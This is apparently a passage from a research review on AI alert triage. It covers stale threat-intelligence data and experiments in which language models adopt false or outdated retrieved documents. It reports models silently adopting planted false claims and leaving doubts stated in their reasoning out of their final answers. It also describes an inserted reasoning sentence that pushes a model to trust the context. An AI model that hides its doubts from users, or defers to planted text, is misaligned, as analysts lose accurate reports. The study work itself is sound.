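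- **Dynamic addresses** pass from one user to another. The researchers found them through test devices in people's homes whose addresses changed about once a day.

Of 2.2 million listed addresses, about 1.3% were shared and 1% were dynamic. Both figures are minimums, because the methods miss shared addresses without several BitTorrent users and dynamic addresses in networks without a test device. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), an account of the same study, reports that the lists removed 77% of the dynamic addresses within two days. Many of the remaining 23% had probably passed to someone else by then. Some reused addresses stayed listed for 44 days, the full length of the longer collection period, so the true maximum may be higher.

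Malware servers can stay on lists much longer. In three of the feeds that Li and colleagues studied, more than 40% of the entries had also been listed about two years earlier. The researchers did not check whether those servers were still active, so some of the old entries may have been correct. Cossaro and colleagues cite a finding by Umizaki and colleagues that only 0.03% of entries on unmaintained blocklists were still valid.

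Many feeds record when someone saw an attack but give no expiry date. Li and colleagues treated such entries as valid for 30 days, a common setting. An agent that receives an entry without the date of the sighting cannot apply even this rough rule.

Domain warnings go out of date too. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,491 reports in which customers of a large security vendor said it had wrongly flagged a domain. The vendor's staff accepted 98% of the reports, and half of all reports came more than 120 days after the detection. Many of the accepted reports concerned small businesses that had cleaned up their compromised websites before the complaint, so the original warning was correct but had become stale.

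These reports cannot give an overall error rate because customers report only the errors they notice. Customers filed about 20,000 reports a year, while the vendor flagged 1.6 million new domains a day. The error rate could be higher among the domains that reach triage, since someone in the organisation has usually contacted them, often for a legitimate reason.

### When no scanner flags a file

Li and colleagues also looked up files on VirusTotal by hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Three of the feeds gave very different results.

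| Feed | Files listed | Not found on VirusTotal | Found, but no engine flagged it | Flagged by at least one engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's exchange | 944,257 (80,000 sampled) | 37% | 50.5% | 12% |
| Malware list from a paid aggregator | 39,702 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 99.94% |
| Open-source reports from the same aggregator | 829 | 19% | 0.8% | 80% |

How much "no engine flags it" should lower suspicion therefore depends on the kind of file. If harmless files are almost never flagged, the likelihood ratio of an empty result is about 0.88 for malware like that on Facebook's exchange, 88% of which VirusTotal either lacked or did not flag. If the backup-vendor alert had involved such a file, this result would lower the chance of an attack only from 67% to 64%. For malware like that on the aggregator's list, the ratio is about 0.0006, and the chance would fall to 0.1%, low enough to close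 the alert.

Both ratios are rough. Li and colleagues suggest that the Facebook files may be threats aimed at Facebook's users, such as malicious browser extensions, which most antivirus vendors have little reason to look for. If some of the files were harmless, the 0.88 understates how strongly an empty result indicates safety. The aggregator's 99.94% may be too high, because at least half of its files appeared on the list on or before the day VirusTotal first received them, which could mean that the list and VirusTotal share a source.

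A new file is more like those on Facebook's exchange, because antivirus engines have had little time to start detecting it. An empty result for such a file is weak evidence of safety, even though it can look like dozens of independent clean verdicts. Li and colleagues give one detection result per file and do not track how verdicts change from day to day, so their data cannot show how long an agent should wait before trusting an empty result. An agent can at least check whether VirusTotal has the file and when it first received it.

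Some customers in Liu and colleagues' study argued that a domain was harmless because VirusTotal showed no detections, but the researchers found that VirusTotal missed a notable number of malicious domains listed elsewhere. Other customers dismissed one to three detections as mistakes. There is no agreed number of detections at which a domain counts as malicious. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a large vendor's verdicts spread to other feeds, so several engines flagging the same domain may be repeating one error.

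### Ownership and asset records

Ownership records can mislead even when they are up to date. *Back-to-the-Future Whois* (2022) describes an address block, most of which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sold to Amazon in a transfer completed in 2019. When researchers used current ownership records to interpret older data, they wrongly attributed some British universities' use of MIT addresses to Amazon. The mistake significantly changed the results for only one country in their analysis, the UK. This example is the reverse of the backup-vendor case, since the record was current and the event was old. An agent investigating old logs could make the same mistake, which would produce a false assurance if the agent trusts the new owner more than the old one.

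For asset records, the closest measurement is of whether security software is working. Help Net Security's *Your security stack looks fine from the dashboard and that’s the problem* covers a 2026 report in which devices were in a protected state 79% of the time. The average device therefore spent about 76 days a year without reliable protection, even though dashboards reported coverage. An asset note marking a device as "protected" would be wrong on those days. These figures do not measure how often an asset database lists the wrong owner or role.

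### Infected machines marked as mitigated

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors laptops and servers for attacks and can remove malware. It marks an alert as "mitigated" to indicate that the threat has been dealt with. The Hacker News (2026) reported that EDR software had already applied this label to 51% of the machines that later scans found to be infected.

The figure comes from Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026), which covers alerts from the company's customers in 2025. Intezer scanned the live memory of machines involved in 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections. The 51% is the share of these infected machines that had been marked as mitigated, about 1,300, not the share of all machines marked as mitigated that were still infected. Intezer's own account, *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), reports that 1.6% of the scanned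 machines were still infected despite being marked as mitigated, which also comes to about 1,300.

Neither account gives the number of scanned machines that had the label, which is needed to calculate how often the label is wrong. Schonberg reports that EDR software had automatically mitigated less than half of all endpoint alerts. If the same was true of the scanned machines, fewer than 41,000 had the label, and it was wrong for at least 3.2% of them. The label would then be at least as common on infected machines as on clean ones, so it should not lower suspicion. This estimate is rough because the accounts do not explain how Intezer chose which machines to scan.

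Intezer also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells an automated triage service that includes these memory scans, and Schonberg uses the findings to promote it. The company used its own tools to determine which machines to count as infected, and neither account mentions an outside check.

The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), written from Intezer's perspective, applies the finding to models that triage alerts. A model might see only that the EDR software detected malware, quarantined it and rated the alert low severity. The article argues that even a well-calibrated model should close such an alert with high confidence, because most alerts like it are harmless, but it reports no test of this. Nothing in the example input contradicts the label, so weighing the evidence more carefully would not help. The model would need new raw evidence,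 such as a memory scan, to discover the infection.

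## Question-answering experiments with false documents

Wrong enrichment does harm only if the model follows it. Most experiments on how often models do so use general-knowledge questions instead of alerts, because researchers can check both the right answer and whether the model already has it. The basic design has three steps:

1. Ask a model questions with no documents, and keep the ones it answers correctly.
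2. Ask those questions again, each with a document that supports a particular wrong answer.
3. Count how often the model now gives that wrong answer.

The count gives the follow rate, which is the share of cases with a planted false claim in which the answer repeats that claim. Without step 1, a model that never had the right answer would appear misled by the document. Choosing the false answer in advance lets researchers distinguish deference to the document from unrelated mistakes.

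### Early experiments

Early studies made false documents by swapping one name for another, and the models mostly kept their own answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were too crude. For example, a passage that names London as the US capital may still mention the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting an answer that contradicted the model's own, and the models became far more receptive. When GPT-4 was given two such passages and none supporting its own answer, it kept that answer only 9% of the time. Some of its original answers were wrong, so this figure measures receptiveness, not how often the model made a mistake.

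*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about facts such as drug doses, sports records and names. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 63%. The paper's headline figure of over 60% describes only these two models, and Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time. The models followed a document less often the further its answer was from the truth. For example, the researchers changed the name Bob Green slightly, to Rob Greene, and comically, to Blob Lawnface. A stale vendor note is closer to the slight change, because a real company's name doesn't look odd.

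### Newer models and plausible errors

Newer models still follow false documents when the error is plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, on advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. For each question, one language model chose the wrong option that people were most likely to mistake for the truth, and another wrote a document supporting it. The researchers kept only the 86 questions that every tested model answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided.

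In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. The models also followed most of the false documents in an older test set but resisted those in FaithEval, which contradict common sense. This fits the earlier finding about implausible errors.

Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Luo and colleagues call it silent adoption when a model takes the wrong answer without mentioning a conflict, and flagged adoption when it mentions the conflict but takes the wrong answer anyway. Silent adoption was more common. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings of a conflict.

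Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. In triage, flagging the conflict could let an analyst catch the mistake, but only if someone reads the report before the alert is closed. It may therefore be worth searching an agent's reasoning for doubts missing from its verdict.

A further experiment gave the models writing tasks, from personal notes to official leaflets, based on the false documents. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. None of the five models became more cautious in every comparison where the researchers expected more caution, such as when the stakes were higher. A triage agent may likewise fail to take more care when wrongly closing an alert would do serious harm.

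### The effect of instructions

How often a model follows a false document also depends on the prompt. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took passages that supported the right answer and changed one statement in each to support a wrong answer of the same type. They gave the models one of two instructions:

- **Strict:** treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even when they appear mistaken.
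- **Soft:** let prior knowledge override the documents when the two conflict.

They also placed the answer near the beginning, middle or end of the passage. With two instructions, three positions and two kinds of passage (original and edited), each question had 12 versions. In one example, a model answered "Tomb Raider" without a passage. When given the edited passage, it kept that answer under the soft instruction but switched to the planted "Uncharted" under the strict one.

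Their main measure, the misleading rate, is a follow rate that counts only questions the model answered correctly without documents:

misleading rate = right answers that switched to the planted answer / all right answers given without documents

A response that contains both the right answer and the planted one does not count as a switch. GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 English medical questions correctly unaided. Given the edited passages, it switched to the planted answer on about 195 of those 912 under the strict instruction and about 89 under the soft one.

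The study covered fifteen systems: seven models accessed through online services, four small open-weight models, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The table gives the misleading rate, averaged over the three positions.

| System | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical (English), strict | Medical (English), soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
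| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% | 21% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% | 19% | 8% |
| Average of the seven online models | 22% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Average of the four small open-weight models | 37% | 25% | 40% | 23% |
| Average of the four search agents | 48% | 38% | 50% | 40% |

The strict instruction tells the model to believe the document, so some increase is unsurprising, but the instruction also brought little benefit. With the original passages, the online models averaged about 90% accuracy on the trivia questions under either instruction. In a separate check of 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict instruction raised the rate of harmful switches by 14 and 10 percentage points. It did not clearly help the models correct their own wrong answers when the passage was right. A triage prompt that describes the asset database as authoritative "even if it looks wrong" might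 therefore cause more false closures without helping the model use accurate notes, though nobody tested that here.

The search agents had the highest rates under both instructions. This is a concern for triage, which also depends on searching and using the results, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of search training. The agents differ from the other systems in more than search training, and each system's rate covers only the questions it could answer unaided, so the question sets differ.

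On average, models also followed a false statement more often when it came at the end of a passage. In the trivia test under the strict instruction, the rate was 37% for statements at the end and 30% for those in the middle. A smaller paired test confirmed that difference for the strict instruction only. Since the researchers moved the statement within a single passage, the result does not show that models are also more likely to follow the last tool output in a long investigation.

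GPT-5.6's rates are well below the majority that Luo and colleagues found across their five models. Differences between the documents probably explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues changed one statement in a genuine passage, so the surrounding text could still point to the right answer, whereas Luo and colleagues used documents that supported a carefully chosen wrong answer throughout. A one-line vendor note has no surrounding text to reveal the error, so GPT-5.6's rates may be too low an estimate for such notes.

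### Why accuracy hides the source of an answer

A model can answer correctly without noticing that a retrieved document is false. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have detected the conflict, ignored the document or repeated what it remembered. The paper calls it context compliance when retrieved text determines the answer despite conflicting with the model's prior knowledge.

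To make the process visible, they had the model write out five steps:

1. Give the answer that the document implies.
2. Give its own answer.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions, each with an original and an altered document. With the altered documents, the model answered correctly 63.0% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 78.1% with the five steps. A single instruction to override the document when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, so much of the gain did not require the five steps.

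The five steps also made the model reject good documents. With the original documents, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. Given these figures, the steps improve overall accuracy only if more than 54% of documents are false.

The experiment also shows why accuracy is hard to interpret. Gemini was right more often with altered documents (63.0%) than with no documents (44.7%). Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered documents still contained other clues to the right answer. They did not first select questions that the model could answer unaided, so the drop from 84.9% to 63.0% does not show how often a false claim replaced a right answer.

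In a harsher test, the model's only document for each of 500 questions was a common misconception. Accuracy was 15% with the ordinary prompt and 62% with the five steps. The test did not include a run without documents, so it is unclear how many mistakes the misconceptions caused.

The written steps are not always a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The five steps had raised the accuracy of three Claude models by 2 to 5 points, but the inserted sentence hardly changed it, so there is no good evidence that the written comparison caused the improvement. Gemini's result is also ambiguous, because the inserted sentence worked partly as an instruction.

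A triage report can likewise contain a careful explanation of why the vendor note outweighs the process record when something else determined the verdict. Rerunning the alert without the note would test the note's influence more directly.

Gemini's own ratings of conflict also helped little. To save computation, Chen and colleagues tried using the five steps only when Gemini rated the contradiction between the document and its current answer as strong, which it did for 30% of the questions. Accuracy on altered documents was 68.5%, compared with an expected 67.5% if they had picked 30% of the questions at random. They tried only one cutoff, so a better one may exist.

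### Confidence and abstention

Following a false document would be less dangerous if the model also became less confident or abstained. "Confidence" can mean token probability, which is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, such as a word or part of a word, as it generates its answer. It can also mean stated confidence, which is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 90% sure". A model can assign a high probability to the words of its answer and still describe itself as unsure, so findings about one measure may not apply to the other. A triage product's confidence score could be either of these or come from a separate classifier, as in Pham and Tran's system.

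Wu and colleagues found that models switched to the document's answer less often when the token probabilities of their unaided answers were higher. For the question type where this relationship was strongest, each 10-point rise in probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the rate of following the document.

The researchers then had the system use the unaided answer whenever its average token probability was higher than that of the answer given with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. The two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, so the researchers also tried comparing each answer's percentile rank within its own set, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. The percentile method chose the unaided answer more often, which suggests that including a document had inflated the raw probabilities. But the measured rate of keeping a wrong answer when the document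 was right also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

These results do not show whether a model that writes "95% confident" would lower that number when its document is false. The method also needs token probabilities, which some model providers do not supply.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used another measure, an estimate of whether the model can answer the question from memory. Models replaced their own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the estimate was below 0.3, but 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. A model cannot answer a triage question from memory, so the estimate for such a question should be low. If the pattern carries over, triage falls in the range where models most often accept the document's answer.

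Abstention depends on whether the model recognizes that its evidence is inadequate. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition to 115 human-labelled examples with 93% accuracy.

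When the context was insufficient, the larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. But leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time in these cases, so always abstaining would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when the model should answer by combining a label for whether the context was sufficient with a measure of the model's confidence. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

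A sufficiency check would not reliably stop the false closure in the backup-vendor case. On its own, the vendor note is sufficient context because it plausibly explains the traffic. With the logs included, the context should count as contradictory, but only if the checker makes the inference that the triage model missed.

Models may also abstain more readily when evidence is missing than when it conflicts. Xie and colleagues let models answer "uncertain", and the 2023 version of ChatGPT did so 72% of the time when given a single irrelevant passage. When the researchers added two relevant passages that supported opposite answers, it did so only 2.7% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a test that only removes evidence would not detect this weakness.

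### Training models to follow or resist context

Developers can also train models to handle these conflicts. Xu and colleagues noted opposing aims, one of which is to make models follow retrieved documents more closely.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a training set of 99,094 examples. To make each one, software finds the name, date or number that answers a question, replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, and marks the replacement as the correct answer. In one example, the software replaced Saint Bernadette with Kiyomori as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes, so a model trained on it earns credit for answering "Kiyomori".

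Such training could make false closures more common. Some of the altered passages are absurd, such as one that says an actor was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Rewarding a model for accepting them could teach it to ignore implausibility, which otherwise helps protect it from false documents. It could also teach the model to disregard the background knowledge that makes the logs in the backup-vendor case look suspicious, and the model would then have little reason to doubt the note.

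This is an inference, because Ju and colleagues did not train or test a model on their data. The effect could also be the opposite. Logs are part of the input too, so a model trained to pay closer attention to its input might read the process record more carefully.

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method for training models to resist misleading context while still using good context. It generates training data from debates in which the model being trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticizes them, and a third decides when to stop. TRACE keeps the right and wrong answers from these debates and trains the model to make the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Some examples reward the model for using the document, and others for resisting it. The debates take place only while the training data is being prepared, so they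 do not slow the finished model.

The table shows the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly under an exact-match test. The ranges cover three types of question.

| Context | Ordinary retrieval prompt | After TRACE training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66–74% | 87–91% |
| Wrong | 8–13% | 37–48% |
| Self-contradictory | 59.5% | 90.6% |

The trained model resisted false documents better and also made better use of correct ones, so it had not simply learned to distrust everything. But resistance to false documents cannot explain the whole gain. On the questions paired with false documents, the untrained model scored only 26–32% when given no document, which is lower than the trained model scored with a false one. Some of the improvement came from more complete answers. Removing the part of the training that discourages unfinished answers lowered the average score across correct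 and false documents from 65.5% to 61.4%.

The self-contradictory case is closest to triage because the conflict is within the supplied text. The untrained model answered only 30% of those questions correctly from memory, so memory alone is unlikely to explain a score of 90.6%. The trained model may have learned to spot features of the benchmark's false passages that a stale asset note might lack.

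Huang and colleagues also left out training examples in which neither the document nor the model's memory supported the right answer. The method therefore teaches a model to choose between the document and its memory, but not to abstain when neither is reliable. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Ye and colleagues gave the model explicit signals about each conflict. Their system measures whether the question and the document concern the same topic and whether they agree on the facts, then passes these scores to the model with an estimate of whether it can answer from memory. The system detected conflicts better than an ordinary prompt, with an F1 score of 84.3 compared with 71.2. The F1 score accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms.

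Its effect on resisting false documents is unclear. According to the abstract, misleading context overrode right answers 29.3 percentage points less often. In the results table, however, the rate of such overrides with Llama 3 8B rises from 19.5 to 61.9, even though lower values are marked as better. If the label is backwards and higher is better, the improvement would be 42.4 points, which does not match the abstract either.

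### When the rival source is a log

Most of these experiments set a document against the model's memory, not against logs in the same input, which could greatly change how often the model follows the document. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its answer 9% of the time when two passages contradicted it and none supported it, and 65% of the time when there was one passage on each side. Logs in the input might therefore protect a triage model better than memory protects a model answering trivia questions.

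The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 was given a passage that agreed with what it already believed, while a triage model has no such prior belief about a particular workstation. A passage that states an answer is also easier to use than a log, because the model has to infer the attack from the log.

The number and order of passages also affected the results. GPT-4 kept its answer 50% of the time when two passages contradicted it and one supported it, compared with 91% when two supported it and one contradicted it. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. If triage models behave the same way, duplicate notes or a different order of tool calls could change a verdict even though the evidence is the same.

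The soft instruction has no direct equivalent in triage either, because the model's own knowledge does not include who rents an address today.

These follow rates do not estimate how often deployed systems make mistakes, because the researchers supplied far more false documents than a normal search would return. Wu and colleagues caution against reading their own results this way. The experimental design applies to alert triage more readily than the numbers do. A researcher could select attack alerts that a model correctly escalates when it sees only the logs, add a false assurance that the activity is harmless to each, and count how many the model then closes.

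## Experiments with outdated documents and threat intelligence

An outdated document can be harder to reject than a false one. Many of the false documents in question-answering experiments contained clues, such as an odd-looking name or surrounding text that still supported the right answer. An outdated document may contain no such clues, because the text is genuine, the source is reputable and the claim was once correct. Checking the author or the plausibility of the claim will not reveal the problem. Other documents from the same period may repeat the claim, and the model may have learned it in training.

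*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines how often outdated documents mislead language models. The title refers to cases where a model answers a question correctly on its own but wrongly after reading an outdated document. None of the study's questions concern security alerts.

### Right answers lost to old guidance

The benchmark contains 317 verified reversals, in which official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled the Chevron decision, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

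Each reversal has an old answer and a current answer, with a short document supporting each. In the main tests, a document contained little more than a year and a recommended approach, so it was more like an asset note than the long passages used in many other experiments.

Models were less reliable on recent changes even when given no documents. Twelve models correctly answered 88–100% of questions about medical reversals settled years before the models' release. On the 87 recent ones, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

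Like Zhou and colleagues in their misleading rate, the researchers counted only questions that a model could answer unaided:

poisoning rate = right answers that became wrong with an outdated document / all right answers given without documents

A response counts as wrong if it repeats the old answer or is unclear, so this rate is slightly broader than a follow rate. The table shows it for two small models on 51 and 53 medical questions.

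| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with a neutral heading | 37% | 30% |
| Document headed "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, with an instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, with the same instruction | 76% | 66% |

The models lost about a third of their right answers without any instruction to trust the document. Telling them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge made each model lose another 19 right answers and corrected none. The "most current" heading alone made a clear difference only for Qwen. A tool that presents every asset record as current could have a similar effect on some triage models.

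With the instruction, poisoning rates varied widely by subject. Across two small and two large Qwen and Llama models, they were 66–91% in medicine, 41–54% in platform policy, 20–62% in law and 17–35% in software. Larger models were not consistently safer, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest rate, 91% in medicine.

GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject, lost 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine. It lost far fewer elsewhere: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. A strong model can therefore be very vulnerable, but the medical rate does not hold across subjects. The paper does not specify the prompt for this test, and the rate could be lower without an instruction to follow the document.

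The models were generally able to use documents. When current medical documents replaced the outdated ones and the instruction to follow them stayed in place, no right answer became wrong, and six Qwen and Llama models corrected 97–100% of their mistakes. An instruction to follow documents therefore has the same weakness as any fixed rule, because the person writing the prompt may not know whether the retrieved documents will be current.

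### Dates and stated end dates

The outdated and current documents recommend different things, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a second test that changed only the evaluation date, which is the date on which the question is supposedly asked. They selected 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. For each, they gave the model the same historical document, question and two possible answers, once with an evaluation date before the recommendation ended and once with a date after it.

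The measure is the applicability gap:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has been superseded

The gap is 1 if the model always follows the document while it applies and never afterwards, and 0 if the evaluation date makes no overall difference. A gap of 0 can occur whether the model follows the document too often or rejects it too often.

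The researchers presented the time information in three ways. One version gave only the document's date and the evaluation date. The other two also gave the date the recommendation stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
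| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only the two dates, one large model switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases and the other in 7. With a stated end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The small models improved much less.

The poor result with dates alone is partly due to missing information. A document's age does not show when its advice stopped applying, so the model had to know about the reversal from training. When the end date was stated, the model only had to compare two dates. The experiment shows that large models can apply an expiry date they are given, but it does not show that they can work one out.

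Experiments on the models' internal processing support this reading. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the evaluation date and copied the model's internal state at that date from one prompt into the other. Copying from the "still valid" prompt moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores a model gives possible next pieces of text before converting them to probabilities. Copying the internal state at the text around the document's own date moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits. Some of the components involved also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. The tests used up to 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer at each date, so they show how the date can affect an answer but not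 how often it does.

Recognizing that a document is outdated may not be enough to stop a model from following it, either. The researchers asked the two small models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided. Qwen mostly chose "uncertain" and gave wrong answers to 36 of the 49 questions concerned. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so a model that had to state its doubt just before answering might do better. A warning in a triage report such as "this note may be out of date" is not evidence that the model gave the note less weight.

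### When current evidence is also available

An agent can often find both old and new records. The dates should then be more useful, because the agent can prefer the newer record without knowing when the old one expired. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,000 of the 96,124 question-and-answer pairs in their benchmark, which they built from changes to Wikipedia. They gave the models the current date and each document's last modification time, and told them to prioritize the most recent information.

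Adding outdated passages to current ones reduced performance by at least 20%. When only outdated passages were available, models that would otherwise have said they were unsure often gave confident wrong answers. The models tested had 7 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2024, so these results may overstate the problem for current models.

Newer models did much better in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a study of web search that used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. Every prompt gave the current date. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site. Chriss had left the job five months earlier.

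Such mistakes were fairly rare. Across seven model configurations given the same search results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model read only the short extracts in the results list, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Many of the failures were on sports questions.

The models chose whether to open a page, so the difference could partly reflect which questions they found easy. A more direct test put the relevant page in the prompt. On 50 sports claims, gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when it was given the page. For the smaller qwen3-8b, the count fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49. The low rates in this study are consistent with the high rates in the medical tests, where the only document supplied was outdated.

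A triage agent that reads a one-line summary of an asset record is much like a model that reads only search extracts. The summary may omit the date, a later correction or who checked it. Opening the full record might help, but only if it contains newer information.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit conflict" for cases where new evidence makes an old claim out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work, and months later mentions that they have broken a leg. The assistant should no longer suggest cycling, even though nothing in the second message contradicts the first.

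The benchmark has 400 such scenarios in everyday conversations, which can be up to 150,000 tokens long. It tests each in three ways:

- The question asks directly whether the old information still holds.
- The question wrongly assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- The request mentions neither fact, but a good answer depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

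The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question and often retrieved the new information without acting on it.

The backup-vendor alert has the same structure, since nothing in the logs directly contradicts the note. The results suggest that an alert's wording is also a risk. A ticket titled "Backup traffic from finance workstation" introduces the outdated assumption before the agent has read any evidence. These experiments did not test this with alerts, and a short alert would not require the model to search through a long conversation.

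### Failures in threat intelligence

Threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the software flaws they exploit, changes quickly. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) notes that many sources describing entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, are not updated at the same time as the official ones. A model that retrieves several descriptions of one flaw may therefore get contradictory information.

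The closest large study to alert triage is by Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5, and seven models specialized for security, which they call agents. The tasks included linking an incident to an attacker, judging whether a flaw affects a system and recommending a patch. Many of these tasks have no simple right answer, so the researchers identified and coded failures in stages:

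1. Software measured how closely each output matched a reference, such as an official advisory, and sorted the outputs into bands by score.
2. People labelled a sample from each band. Software extended the labels to outputs with similar scores, and people checked the borderline cases.
3. People drafted a list of failure types from a sample of the failures. A language model sorted the rest, and people examined those that fitted no type until no new types appeared.
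4. Four language models independently assigned a type to each failure, then saw one another's choices and chose again. People decided the cases in which the models disagreed or changed their minds.

The result was 15 types in three groups: misleading associations, contradictory knowledge and poor generalization to new threats. Two types of contradictory knowledge are most relevant here. Temporal contradiction appeared in 17.5% of cases for general models and 9.7% for security agents. Conflicting reports appeared in 25.4% and 18.8%, respectively. One case can have several types, so these percentages cannot be added together.

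These appear to be shares of all test cases, not only of the failures. The caption to the results gives the entire dataset as the base, although the coding procedure covers only failures. All 15 shares fell after mitigation, which fits the caption. If they were shares of the remaining failures, removing failures evenly would have left them unchanged.

The 17.5% figure is for temporal contradiction, which the study codes whenever the dates in the output differ from those in the reference. A model that says an attack began in 2022 instead of 2024 is counted even if it never read an outdated report. The study therefore shows that models often get dates wrong in security work, but not how often an outdated report caused the error.

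Meng and colleagues then tested remedies for each type. For temporal contradictions, they changed retrieval to favour recent, corroborated sources and to present the evidence in chronological order with dates. They also told the model to prefer newer evidence unless it was clearly weaker, and otherwise to present both claims. For conflicting reports, they changed retrieval to group passages into consistent accounts, and the model then had to summarize the disagreement and either justify a choice or abstain.

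| Failure type and models | No remedy | Retrieval only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contradiction, general | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Temporal contradiction, security | 9.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting reports, general | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Conflicting reports, security | 18.8% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 3.5% |

Changing what the model received helped more than changing its instructions. It is unclear from the shares how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from abstaining more often, a difference that would matter in a busy SOC.

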